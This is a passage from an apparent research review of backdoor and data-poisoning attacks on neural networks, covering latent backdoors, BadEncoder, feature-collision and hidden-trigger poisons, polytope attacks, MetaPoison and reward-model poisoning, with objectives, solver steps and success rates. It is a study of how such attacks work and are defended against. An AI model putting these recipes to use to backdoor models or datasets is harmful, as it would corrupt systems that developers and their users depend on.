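1. Temporarily give the teacher a new final layer, and train it to tell the target from other examples of the same kind.
2. Compute a trigger that makes other people's images produce representations like the target's.
3. Adjust the teacher's weights to bring those representations even closer.
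4. Put the original final layer back, which removes any label for the target.
5. Publish the teacher, with advice on which layers to leave unchanged.

In the second step, the attacker fixes the trigger's position, a square in the bottom right corner covering 4 per cent of the image, and searches for the pixel pattern Δ that minimises

Σ D(Fₖ(x with Δ), Fₖ(xₜ))

Here Fₖ is the representation at layer k, x is an image from the attacker's collection, xₜ is an image of the target, and D is the mean squared difference. The sum runs over all pairs of images, so a single pattern has to work for everyone. In the third step, the attacker fixes Δ and changes the weights to minimise

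ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(Fₖ(x with Δ), φ)

where φ is the average representation of the target's images. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the network accurate on clean images. The second pulls triggered images towards the target, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose, for example, that the representation has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The target's photographs average (4, 1), and other people's are near (1, 3). After the attack, a stranger's photograph with the trigger maps to (3.8, 1.2). The victim freezes the encoder and trains a final layer that scores the target as z₁ − z₂, with a positive score meaning a match. The stranger scores −2 without the trigger and 2.6 with it. The attacker never saw the final layer, but almost any layer that reliably recognises the target will also classify the triggered stranger as the target. In contrast, the attack in *BadNets* did not make the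 trigger's representation resemble that of any class in the student network.

The table gives the results for four tasks. The last two columns show the student's accuracy on clean images when the attacker had several images of the target.

| Task | Images of the target | Success rate | Success rate with one image | Accuracy, infected teacher | Accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
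| US traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues describe the accuracy of infected and clean models as comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks, but for faces the error rate more than tripled, from 2.6 to 8.2 per cent. To notice the increase, the victim would need a clean teacher to compare with, and may not have one.

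In these experiments, the attacker ideally had images of the target from the same source as the victim's. Yao and colleagues also tested photographs taken under more realistic conditions. The attack depends on the victim leaving the altered layers unchanged. The attacker can encourage this in the instructions, and official tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time already suggested training only the last layer. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, but it could also reduce accuracy on normal inputs. An attacker might try to avoid this defence by using an earlier layer, but the attack worked much less well there. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the large size of early representations, which can have about 25,000 numbers.

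*BadEncoder* (2021) extends the idea to encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which learns representations from unlabelled images or from images paired with text. Classifiers built on the altered encoder for several different tasks all inherit its backdoor. The researchers tested the attack on an ImageNet encoder from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They report high success rates with no loss of accuracy in the classifiers, and found the existing defences they tried insufficient. Such an encoder is a more valuable target than a single classifier because it is meant to be used for tasks its makers didn't plan for.

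### Comparing the attackers' positions

The attackers differ much more in what they do before deployment than in what they need afterwards.

| Design | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, outsourced training | The architecture and all the training data, but not the user's test set | The whole training run and the final parameters | To put the chosen sticker or pixels in the input |
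| Chen and colleagues, added examples | The task, the type of image and the target's label | From 5 to more than 1,000 training examples and their labels | To show the key photograph, edit the image, or wear the glasses |
| Liu and colleagues, altered model | Every parameter of the finished model, but no training data | The parameters, and the version that the victim downloads | To add the computed trigger to the input |
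| Yao and colleagues and *BadEncoder*, altered encoder | The encoder; for a latent backdoor, also some images of the target and a good guess at which layers stay frozen | The encoder's parameters, but not the victim's data or final layers | To add the recorded trigger to an input of the system built on the encoder |

None of these attackers has to query the finished system before using the trigger, but they must give it an input containing the trigger. This is easy if the system accepts photographs uploaded to a website and harder if it uses a supervised camera at a border.

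Chen and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture. An attacker who alters an encoder knows that encoder completely but never sees the final system. The same attack can therefore be white-box with respect to the encoder, where the backdoor is planted, and black-box with respect to the final system, where it takes effect.

### What these designs took from the earlier attacks

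The work of Gu and colleagues resembles that of Sabour and Papernot, but there is little documented influence. Gu and colleagues don't cite Sabour, and they cite Papernot's *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* only once, in a short history of adversarial examples, before explaining how backdoors differ. Their attacker controls the training, so a method for attacking an unseen model would be of no use.

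Chen and colleagues cite Papernot's attack under both its original and final titles, along with his later work on transferability, but only in a list of attacks that alter test inputs, which they contrast with their own. They don't credit Papernot with the idea of an attacker who can't see the model, and their attack uses neither queries nor a substitute model. Some influence is plausible because Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu and Dawn Song had also worked on *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, which studies how to attack a model without seeing it, but they don't mention any. They don't cite Sabour either.

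Liu and colleagues credit model inversion, a family of attacks that reconstruct private information from a trained model, as the source of the technique they use to make both the trigger and the artificial training data. They cite Papernot's paper only among earlier attacks on test inputs, and they don't cite Sabour's. They do cite Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose method Sabour used to reconstruct images from representations, so the two attacks are connected through that work. Both use gradients to find pixels that produce chosen activations, but Sabour matched a whole representation with an almost invisible change, while Liu and colleagues drove one or a few neurons as high as they could with a visible patch.

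The latent backdoor is the closest to Sabour's attack. Both minimise a squared distance between an altered image's representation and a chosen one. Sabour keeps the network fixed and changes the image, whereas Yao and colleagues first change a patch that has to work on many images, then keep the patch fixed and change the network. They present the link between triggers and representations as their own insight, and derive it from a practical problem: the target has no label in the teacher, and the victim will replace the final layer anyway. Someone could reach the same objective from that problem without knowing Sabour's work, so the similar mathematics does not show that Sabour influenced them. The same caution applies to *BadEncoder*.

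### How realistic each position is

All these attackers rely on a victim who gets data, computing power or a model from someone else. In 2017, Gu and colleagues studied how people got ready-made networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source. It listed 39 models on a wiki page, with links to descriptions and download addresses. An attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model or redirect an existing link, break into the server that held the parameters, or replace the file during an unencrypted download.

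A checksum, a short code computed from a file, would reveal some of these changes, but 22 of the linked descriptions had none. For one well-known model, the published checksum didn't match the file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the publisher had forgotten to update the checksum. People could also convert these models to TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks, so a backdoor could have spread beyond Caffe's users.

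This evidence shows that a substitution could have gone unnoticed in one small repository in 2017. It doesn't show that anyone made one, or how well current repositories check their files. Even if a repository checked every file against its checksum, an attacker could publish an altered model under a new name and supply a correct checksum for it. A digital signature, which Gu and colleagues recommended, identifies the publisher but doesn't prove that the model is clean.

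More recent evidence doesn't show how often attackers occupy these positions, but a shared encoder would be a tempting target. The 2026 comparison by Nie and colleagues found that open vision-language models can have late layers much like CLIP's, and when developers build on a few public encoders, an attacker has a reason to tamper with one. The attacker would still have to corrupt the original before its release or get victims to use a tampered copy.

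For an outsider, the easiest approach is probably to alter and republish a model, which requires only public parameters and users willing to trust the new version. A latent backdoor can start the same way, but it also needs the victim to add the right class and keep the right layers frozen. Retraining the whole network unfreezes those layers, but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears.

Adding examples requires less technical skill, but the attacker needs access to the training data. If a company photographs its own employees, that access requires an insider. If a developer collects images and text from the open web, anyone who can publish a page may be able to add examples. A dishonest training contractor has the most control, but needs a customer who outsources the training, and that customer knows whom to blame if the backdoor is discovered.

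## Correctly labelled poisons made by matching representations

Someone who looks through a training set may spot mislabelled photographs. In the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues, for instance, the chosen employee's folder contained pictures of other people. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that uses no mislabelled images. The attacker slightly alters an image from one class so that its representation matches that of an image from another class. The victim labels the altered image correctly and trains on it. Later papers call this method feature collision.

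The attack is meant for cases where the attacker can't alter the input at test time, such as a face recognition system at a staffed entrance. Another example is a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails but can send emails to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. Someone attacking an image classifier could post pictures online and wait for a developer to collect them. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the encoder and its parameters but hasn't seen the training data.

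### The objective and its solver

The attacker chooses a target image t, which the finished model should misclassify, and a base image b from the class that should become its wrong label. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the representation at the next-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, so that a person still gives it the base image's label. The number β (beta) sets the balance. If β is too large, the representations stay far apart, and if it is too small, the poison starts to look odd.

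The solver starts from the base image and alternates two steps:

1. Move the image a short way down the gradient of the first term, which gives x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖².
2. Pull the result back towards the base image, which gives x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ).

The second step is a weighted average of the new image and the base image. Suppose a pixel is 100 in the base image and the gradient step has moved it to 110. If λβ is 0.25, the pixel becomes (110 + 25) / 1.25 = 108. Only the first step needs backpropagation through the network.

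This is nearly the same problem that Sabour and colleagues solved, with the base image as their source and the target as their guide. Sabour and colleagues set a hard limit on the change to each colour value, whereas Shafahi and colleagues penalise the total squared change. In an appendix, Shafahi and colleagues also replace the penalty with a limit of 2 levels out of 255, which gives the same kind of problem as Sabour's, but they solve it by clipping the pixels after each gradient step.

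Even so, *Poison Frogs* cites neither Sabour's paper nor Papernot's black-box attack. It cites Szegedy and Goodfellow for adversarial examples and compares its method mainly with other poisoning attacks. Shafahi and colleagues may have found the objective independently or picked up the idea without citing it, and the matching formulas aren't enough to tell which.

Sabour and colleagues give the altered image to a trained network, which misclassifies it as the guide's class. Shafahi and colleagues instead add the altered image to the training set with its true label. Training then corrects that misclassification, and the correction causes the error the attacker wants.

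### How one poison moves the boundary

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Dogs cluster around (−2, 0) and fish around (2, 0). The final layer uses z₁ as its score, and a positive score means "fish", so the boundary is the vertical line z₁ = 0. The target is an unusual fish at (1, 3), on the correct side of the boundary but well above the other fish.

The attacker alters a picture of a dog until its representation is (0.9, 3.1). A network trained on clean data would classify this poison as a fish. The victim labels it "dog", so the final layer has to learn a boundary that puts it with the other dogs. It can do so by changing the score to z₁ − 0.5z₂, which tilts the top of the line to the right by about 27 degrees. The centres of the two clusters still score −2 and 2, and the poison now scores −0.65, as its label requires. But the target scores −0.5, so the network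 classifies it as a dog too. The target isn't in the training set, so training doesn't penalize this error.

If the two representations were identical, any final layer would classify the images the same way, so the attack would succeed whenever training fit the poison.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 clean images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target. A single poison was enough every time, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on the test images, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by an average of 0.2 per cent. In 2017 Koh and Liang had a success rate of 57 per cent on the same task, using a different method to make poisons.

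The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data, so an attacker doesn't need the victim to train for long.

This was an easy case for the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, including the poison. With more weights than examples, the layer can fit every label exactly, including the poison's, as long as no image appears twice. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't generally expect a perfect success rate. When they added cats as a third class, the attack also worked on all 100 targets they tried. This test is weaker than it seems because the third class adds another 2,048 weights but only 900 images.

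### When every layer can change

Many developers retrain the whole network instead of just the last layer. To study this, Shafahi and colleagues used a small version of AlexNet that classified CIFAR-10 images with 74.5 per cent accuracy. They made a frog image whose representation matched that of an airplane image, added it to the training set, and continued training all the layers.

The single poison failed. Before retraining, the frog and the airplane had almost the same representation. Retraining moved the frog's representation back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the airplanes and the decision boundary barely moved. The researchers concluded that the poison had exploited flaws in the early layers and that training had fixed them. Sabour's reconstructions from early layers still resembled the source, which also suggests that those layers had enough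 information to separate the poison from the target.

To make the poisons harder to separate from the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target at 20 or 30 per cent opacity into each base image before optimising it. Chen and colleagues had also blended patterns into poisons, but their attacker had to alter the test image too, whereas this attack leaves the target unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, so that the network would have to separate the target from all of them at once.

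When this worked, retraining moved the target's representation, along with the poisons, into the region of the base class, while the final boundary still hardly changed. With 50 poisons, about 60 per cent of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog, and 53 per cent made it classify a randomly chosen airplane as a frog. The latter rate rose to 70 per cent for airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

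In a test on one airplane, the attack failed without the blending, without the optimisation, or with all 50 poisons made from the same frog. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the last failure to an effect like adversarial training, in which many altered copies of one picture teach the network to resist such changes. The blending also makes the poisons less clean, since at 30 per cent the target is hard to notice in some images but visible in others. Someone who saw several poisons side by side would be more likely to notice it.

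### Adding a hidden trigger

The attack by Shafahi and colleagues has no trigger, although they write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class. It affects one image, chosen in advance, and depends heavily on that image's exact appearance. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that flipping the target image horizontally reduced the success rate from 92 to 7 per cent. Someone who wants a camera to misidentify their car can't count on the camera taking the same photograph they used to make the poisons.

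*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) used collisions to plant a backdoor. The attacker wants the model to label images from a source class as a target class whenever they contain a small patch. As in other backdoor attacks, the patch should work on images the attacker has never seen. But the poisons don't contain the patch.

To make one poison, the attacker pastes the trigger on a source-class image s, which gives s̃, and chooses a target-class image t. The poison z minimises

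‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The poison therefore looks like the target class and has a correct label, while its representation resembles that of a triggered source image.

For example, suppose source images are near (−2, 0), target images are near (2, 0), and the trigger moves a source image to (−2, 3). A final layer trained on clean data might use z₁ as its score, with a positive score meaning the target class. The trigger would not change this score. The attacker then adds poisons near (−1.8, 2.9) that carry the target label but don't contain the trigger, and the final layer learns the score z₁ + z₂ instead. Ordinary source images still score −2 and target images still score 2, but a source image with the trigger now scores 1 and gets the target label.

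Saha and colleagues write that both *Poison Frogs* and Sabour's paper inspired this method. They say so in their introduction and their threat model, so the link from feature adversaries to backdoors is explicit. They don't specify what they took from each paper. The hard limit on pixel changes matches Sabour's main formula, though it also appears in the appendix of *Poison Frogs*. The idea of putting such images into training data with their correct labels comes from *Poison Frogs*, and they credit only that paper for it when they review earlier poisoning attacks. They cite Papernot's black-box attack only as an example of standard adversarial perturbations.

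The three attacks use the same objective in different roles.

| | Sabour and colleagues | Shafahi and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image the attacker alters | The source image | The base image | An image from the target class |
| Representation it imitates | The guide's | The target image's | That of a source-class image with the trigger |
| Limit on the change | 10 levels per colour value in most tests | An L2 penalty, or 2 levels in one test | 16 levels in most tests |
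| Where the altered image goes | Into the finished network | Into the training set | Into the training set |
| What the network gets wrong | The altered image | The target image, which nobody has altered | New source-class images that contain the trigger |

### Pairing poisons with triggered images

A single poison that matches one triggered image may only work for that image, with the trigger in the same place. To make the backdoor general, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisons together:

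1. Take K random images from the target class as the first versions of the poisons.
2. Take K random images from the source class and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
3. Pair every poison with a different triggered image, preferring pairs whose representations are close.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce the total squared distance within the pairs, and move any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.
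5. Return to step 2 with new source images and positions, and stop when the distances are small.

Using each triggered image only once keeps the poisons from all moving towards the same few images. Finding the best set of pairs takes time, so the researchers instead go through the poisons in order and pair each one with the closest remaining triggered image.

The shortcut can produce poor pairs. Suppose poison A is at distance 2 from triggered image X and 3 from Y, while poison B is at distance 1 from X and 6 from Y. If the algorithm matches A first, it pairs A with X and B with Y, for a total distance of 8. Pairing A with Y and B with X would give a total of 4. A bad pairing probably does little lasting harm, though, because the algorithm draws new images and makes new pairs at every step.

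### How well hidden triggers work

In the main experiments, the encoder was AlexNet up to layer FC7, and the victim trained only a new final layer to separate two ImageNet classes. The limit ε was 16 levels out of 255. The trigger was a random pattern of coloured blocks measuring 30 × 30 pixels, or 1.8 per cent of a 224 × 224 image. Saha and colleagues made 400 poisons and kept the 100 that matched best. They added these to 800 clean images of the target class, so one in nine images in that class was a poison. They made the poisons from images separate from the victim's training images.

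The table gives the classifier's accuracy, averaged over ten pairs of classes. A low figure in the last column means that the attack worked.

| Classes | Clean images, poisoned network | Triggered source images, clean network | Triggered source images, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random pairs | 98.2% | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet, hand-picked pairs | 99.6% | 99.7% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet, pairs of dog breeds | 94.4% | 94.7% | 41.9% |
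| CIFAR-10, random pairs | 97.1% | 99.3% | 18.2% |

The clean network classified almost all the triggered images correctly, so the patch doesn't work just by covering the object. But with only two classes, the poisoned network's accuracy of 43.7 per cent means the trigger worked on 56.3 per cent of images, so an attacker who gets one attempt would have little better than an even chance of success.

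The attack did much better on CIFAR-10, but under easier conditions. The attacker used 800 poisons and a patch that covered 6 per cent of the image, always in the same corner. With 1,500 training images per class, the poisons made up about a third of the target class.

On ImageNet, patch size affected the attack much more than ε, the limit on how much the poisons may be changed. A 60 × 60 patch reduced accuracy on triggered images to 11.8 per cent, while a 15 × 15 patch left it at 63.0 per cent. Halving ε to 8 levels only raised accuracy from 43.7 to 46.0 per cent, so the attacker can alter the poisons less without weakening the attack much.

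Hiding the trigger also weakens the attack only slightly. Saha and colleagues compared their poisons with those in *BadNets*, which have a visible trigger and the wrong label. The table gives accuracy on triggered source images for different numbers of poisons.

| Type of poison | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, wrong label | 55.5% | 42.4% | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| Hidden trigger, correct label | 60.5% | 43.7% | 30.0% | 21.4% |

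The attack also worked on a classifier with 20 classes, where the attacker added 400 poisons to about 1,100 images of the target class. The classifier labelled 69.3 per cent of triggered images from one chosen source class as the target class. When the source could be any of the other classes, the rate fell to 30.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent by chance, because the triggered images then vary much more and a limited set of poisons can't represent them all. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a single source class, the attack succeeded 36 per cent of the time with 400 poisons and 63.4 per cent with 1,000 poisons.

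### What an inspector can no longer see

Earlier backdoor poisons usually had a wrong label and a visible trigger. The poisons made by Saha and colleagues have neither, so a defender can't find them by checking labels or looking for a repeated patch. The patch first appears when the attacker uses it, so even a defender who finds a poison can't tell what the trigger looks like by viewing it. A statistical test designed to find poisoned images also missed them for most pairs of classes.

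Saha and colleagues support the claim about human inspection with sample images rather than a test of real inspectors. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite better evidence in *SAGE*, where they present their own defence. In the study they cite, 48 professional annotators examined poisons from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 per cent of those that altered the image but kept the correct label, a result close to chance.

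A correctly labelled poison can still look visibly altered. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced Shafahi's attack, it changed one picture of a cat beyond recognition. The penalty in the original objective discourages large changes but doesn't prevent them. When the researchers limited changes to 8 levels, feature collision's success rate in the same experiment fell from 92 to 7 per cent.

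### Retesting both attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed other parts of each experiment one at a time to see how much the results depended on the original choices. They measured each success rate over 100 trials.

| Test | Feature collision | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 18% |
| A more common optimiser, with normalised and randomly varied training images | 51% | 11% |
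| Encoder trained on CIFAR-100, then adapted to CIFAR-10 | 16% | 25% |

The 92 per cent for feature collision is higher than the 60 per cent that Shafahi and colleagues reported, although both tests let every layer change. The training settings differed, including the number of passes through the data, so 60 per cent isn't an upper limit. In both tests, the victim started from a network that had already learned the same dataset and continued training it with the poisons added. A developer adapting a network to a new task would normally use new data, and both attacks became much weaker under that more realistic condition.

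The researchers then set a common benchmark on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels and a 5 × 5 trigger. The attacker knew the frozen encoder and could poison 25 of the 2,500 training images. Feature collision succeeded 22 per cent of the time and the hidden trigger 10 per cent. With 250 poisons, the number of images in each class, feature collision reached 93 per cent, but the hidden trigger stayed at 10 per cent.

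The hidden-trigger poisons made up a tenth of their class in the first of these tests, almost the same share as in Saha's ImageNet experiments, so a lack of poisons can't explain the weak result. The benchmark had ten classes instead of two, a tighter limit on changes and a different network, any of which could have contributed.

Both attacks almost always failed when the victim trained a network from scratch. With 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, feature collision succeeded 1.33 per cent of the time and the hidden trigger 2.67 per cent. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used a looser limit of 16 levels, but the hidden trigger still worked on only 4.09 per cent of images on average. Their own attack, which matches training gradients instead of representations, averaged 80.47 per cent.

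This failure makes sense because the poison matches the triggered image only in the attacker's copy of the encoder, and a new network will develop a different representation. Sabour's altered images rarely kept the guide's label on other networks for the same reason. When a network is trained from scratch, every layer can also learn features that place the poison with its own class, as the early layers did in Shafahi's frog experiment.

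Partial retraining falls between the two cases. Saha and colleagues made poisons by matching representations at AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then let the victim train the three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy on triggered images was 64.6 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent when the victim trained only the last layer. The trigger still caused errors on about a third of the images because the convolutional layer had not changed.

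### What the attacker still needs

A hidden trigger makes the poisons hard to recognise, but the attacker still has to know the encoder, and the victim has to leave most of it unchanged. The attacker also needs enough poisons in a particular class and must be able to add the trigger at test time.

The number of poisons required could be an obstacle. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. It supplied more than one image in nine, the share of poisons in Saha's main experiment, only for dogs. An attacker who controls one website may therefore be unable to supply enough poisons, but an attacker could also post images on several sites.

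A tenth of one class can be as little as 0.01 per cent of the whole dataset, as in the face dataset that Chen and colleagues poisoned. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could have controlled that share of a large web dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. But the attacker would have to find domains with enough images of the right class, which is harder than controlling the same number of random images.

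Later attacks apply collisions to other kinds of data. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) uses the hidden-trigger scheme on speech, altering recordings from the target class until their representations match those of source-class recordings that contain a trigger. It also relies on adding many poisons.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models that generate pictures from written prompts. Developers often refine these models by asking people which of two pictures they prefer, then using the answers to train a reward model that scores pictures. The attacker submits a harmless-looking picture whose representation matches an unwanted concept, paired with a picture of lower quality. If annotators prefer the better picture, the reward model learns to favour the concept when the prompt contains the trigger, and the generator then learns to produce it. The highest success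 rate across two generators and two training methods was 96.88 per cent.

Duan and colleagues cite *Poison Frogs* as the precedent for their use of collisions. Reward models often rely on a frozen public encoder such as CLIP, which gives the attacker nearly the same advantage that Shafahi's attacker had with Inception-v3. But when the attacker can't choose the preference labels, they still need to know the reward model's architecture and have full access to its encoder. They must also be able to submit pictures for annotation, which Duan and colleagues assume they can. Some developers now use a vision-language model in place of human annotators, and nobody has tested whether it would prefer the poisoned picture.

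## Poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

The collision attacks of Shafahi, Saha and their colleagues need a copy of the victim's encoder, because a poison whose representation is close to the target's in one network may not be close in another. In the earlier example, a picture of a dog had the representation (0.9, 3.1), close to the target fish at (1, 3). A separately trained encoder might put the same picture at (−1.7, 0.4), among the other dogs, and the fish at (1.2, 2.5). The victim's final layer could then fit the poison's label without moving its boundary and still classify the fish correctly.

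In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) look for poisons that work on an encoder the attacker has never seen or queried. They consider this harder than Papernot's black-box attack because a poisoned model forms its decision boundary while learning from the poisons, whereas Papernot's attacker faces a boundary that is unknown but fixed. Papernot's attacker can also query the target model, but someone who leaves poisons on the web may never get access to the models that learn from them. Instead of relying on queries, Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect a training set similar to the victim's and train substitute models on it.

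Zhu and colleagues draw explicitly on earlier black-box attacks. They cite Papernot's paper for training substitute models and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* for using several substitutes at once. They take the idea of matching representations from *Poison Frogs* and don't cite Sabour.

### Surrounding the target

An attacker could make each poison's activations match the target's in several substitute networks. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, the poisons often failed to match the target in the victim's network. They also looked suspicious, because each substitute adds hundreds or thousands of activations to match, and the optimiser tends to match them by making parts of the target visible in the poison. In one example, a fish's tail appeared in a picture of a hook.

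The Convex Polytope attack places several poisons around the target so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs. A linear final layer then gives the target the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. Suppose two poisons score 1 and 3, and a positive score means "dog". A target halfway between them scores 2. In another network, the target might lie three quarters of the way from the first poison to the second and score 2.5. Both networks label the target "dog", even if it is far from both poisons.

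Zhu and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the target lies outside the region that the poisons enclose, some linear classifier gives all the poisons their own label and the target a different one.

With m substitutes and k poisons, the attack solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼφᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

subject to cᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1 and ‖xⱼ − bⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φᵢ(t) is the target's representation in substitute i, xⱼ is the poison made from base image bⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is that poison's weight. Each substitute has its own weights, so the target can lie in a different place among the poisons in each network. The division stops a network with large activations from dominating the sum. The solver alternates between finding the best weights and taking one gradient step on the poisons. It also uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step, so a few stored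 networks behave like a much larger collection.

In the experiments, each victim model used an encoder trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a new final layer trained on 500 others, 50 from each class. The attacker altered five of the 50 ship images, 1 per cent of the fine-tuning set, to make the victim classify a particular image of a frog as a ship. The 18 substitute models came from six architectures, and the eight victims included two architectures that the substitutes lacked. Ensemble collisions succeeded at most half the time on every victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most of them.

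When the victim retrained every layer, poisons aimed only at the last representation almost never worked. Applying the objective at several depths raised the success rate above 60 per cent on architectures the attacker had used as substitutes. GoogLeNet, which was not a substitute in this test, remained very difficult to poison.

### Centring the target

Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the region, so minimizing it does not move the target further from the edge. Suppose two poisons have the values 0 and 10 in a one-dimensional representation. A target at 0.1 already gives zero loss, but it ends up outside if the victim's network shifts it down by 0.5. A target at 5 could shift by up to 5 in either direction and stay inside.

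Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore fix every weight at 1/k and solve

minimise Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

with the same limit on the pixels. The loss is now zero only when the target is at the average of the poisons. This also removes the slowest step of the earlier attack. For 4,000 iterations, the average running time fell from 1,002 minutes to 47.

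After 800 iterations with five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time and Convex Polytope 37.25 per cent. With ten poisons, the rates were 57.75 and 51.25 per cent. These averages cover all eight victims, six of which shared an architecture with a substitute. Bullseye Polytope's advantage was larger when the victim retrained every layer. In that setting, a version of the attack that averaged representations over three random dropout patterns beat Convex Polytope by about 24 percentage points on three of the four unseen architectures. The fourth, GoogLeNet, again resisted both attacks.

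The substitutes in these tests were trained on the same images as the victim's encoder. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes and the victim's encoder on separate halves of the data, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time. An attacker who can't see the victim's model therefore still benefits greatly from knowing its encoder's training data.

Bullseye Polytope can also make the attack less dependent on a single picture. The attacker can replace φᵢ(t) with the average representation of several pictures of the same object. When the attacker used five pictures of a car from different angles and the victim trained only a final layer, the poisons worked on 49.56 per cent of unseen pictures of that car. This was over 16 percentage points more than with one picture, and it required no extra poisons.

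### The common benchmark

Both attacks look less effective on the 25-poison version of the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The attacker has a single ResNet-18 as a substitute, and the victim trains only a final layer on top of an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100. Aghakhani and colleagues report these results and also test the same poisons on more networks.

| Attack | Encoder the attacker has | Same architecture, different weights | Four other architectures |
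|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 4–7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 4–8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 6–9% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 6% | 3–14% |

Bullseye Polytope far outperforms the other attacks when the attacker has the victim's encoder, but changing only the encoder's weights cuts its success rate from 85 to 10 per cent. Each figure comes from about 100 trials, so differences of two or three percentage points between attacks on unseen networks may be due to chance.

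These results probably differ from the earlier ones because the attacker had one substitute network instead of 18, which leaves the poisons fitted too closely to that network. The tighter pixel limit explains little of the gap. In a separate test, reducing Bullseye Polytope's limit from 0.1 to 0.03, close to the benchmark's 8 levels, only lowered its success rate from 42.5 to 33 per cent.

### Simulating the victim's training

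A victim who trains from scratch has no finished encoder for the attacker to imitate, even approximately. The attacker's real goal is to choose poisons X that minimise

L_adv(t, y_adv; θ*(X)), where θ*(X) minimises L_train(clean data and X; θ)

The first loss is low when the trained model gives the target t the wrong label y_adv, and θ*(X) denotes the parameters training produces. To solve this directly, the attacker would have to work out how every change to a poison affects an entire training run, which is impractical for a deep network.

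Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate only two training steps:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

The attack then changes the poisons in the direction that most reduces L_adv at θ₂.

By looking ahead to the result of a training step, an attacker can work out how to change a training example. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, and outputs wx, and a training example has x = 1 and the label 3. With the loss ½(wx − 3)² and learning rate α = 0.1, a training step adds 0.1 × (3 − wx) × x to the weight, which becomes 1.2. If the attacker raises x to 1.2, the same step gives 1.216. An attacker who wants a larger weight can therefore tell that raising x helps, while leaving the label unchanged.

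Poisons made for one network at one point in training don't work well on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore average the loss over 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and restart each network from new random weights when its training ends. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on a GPU.

They first repeated Shafahi's experiment with a victim who retrains every layer. About 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100 per cent success rate, without blending the target into the poisons. The poisons' representations were not close to the target's, so the attack had moved the target across the boundary without a collision.

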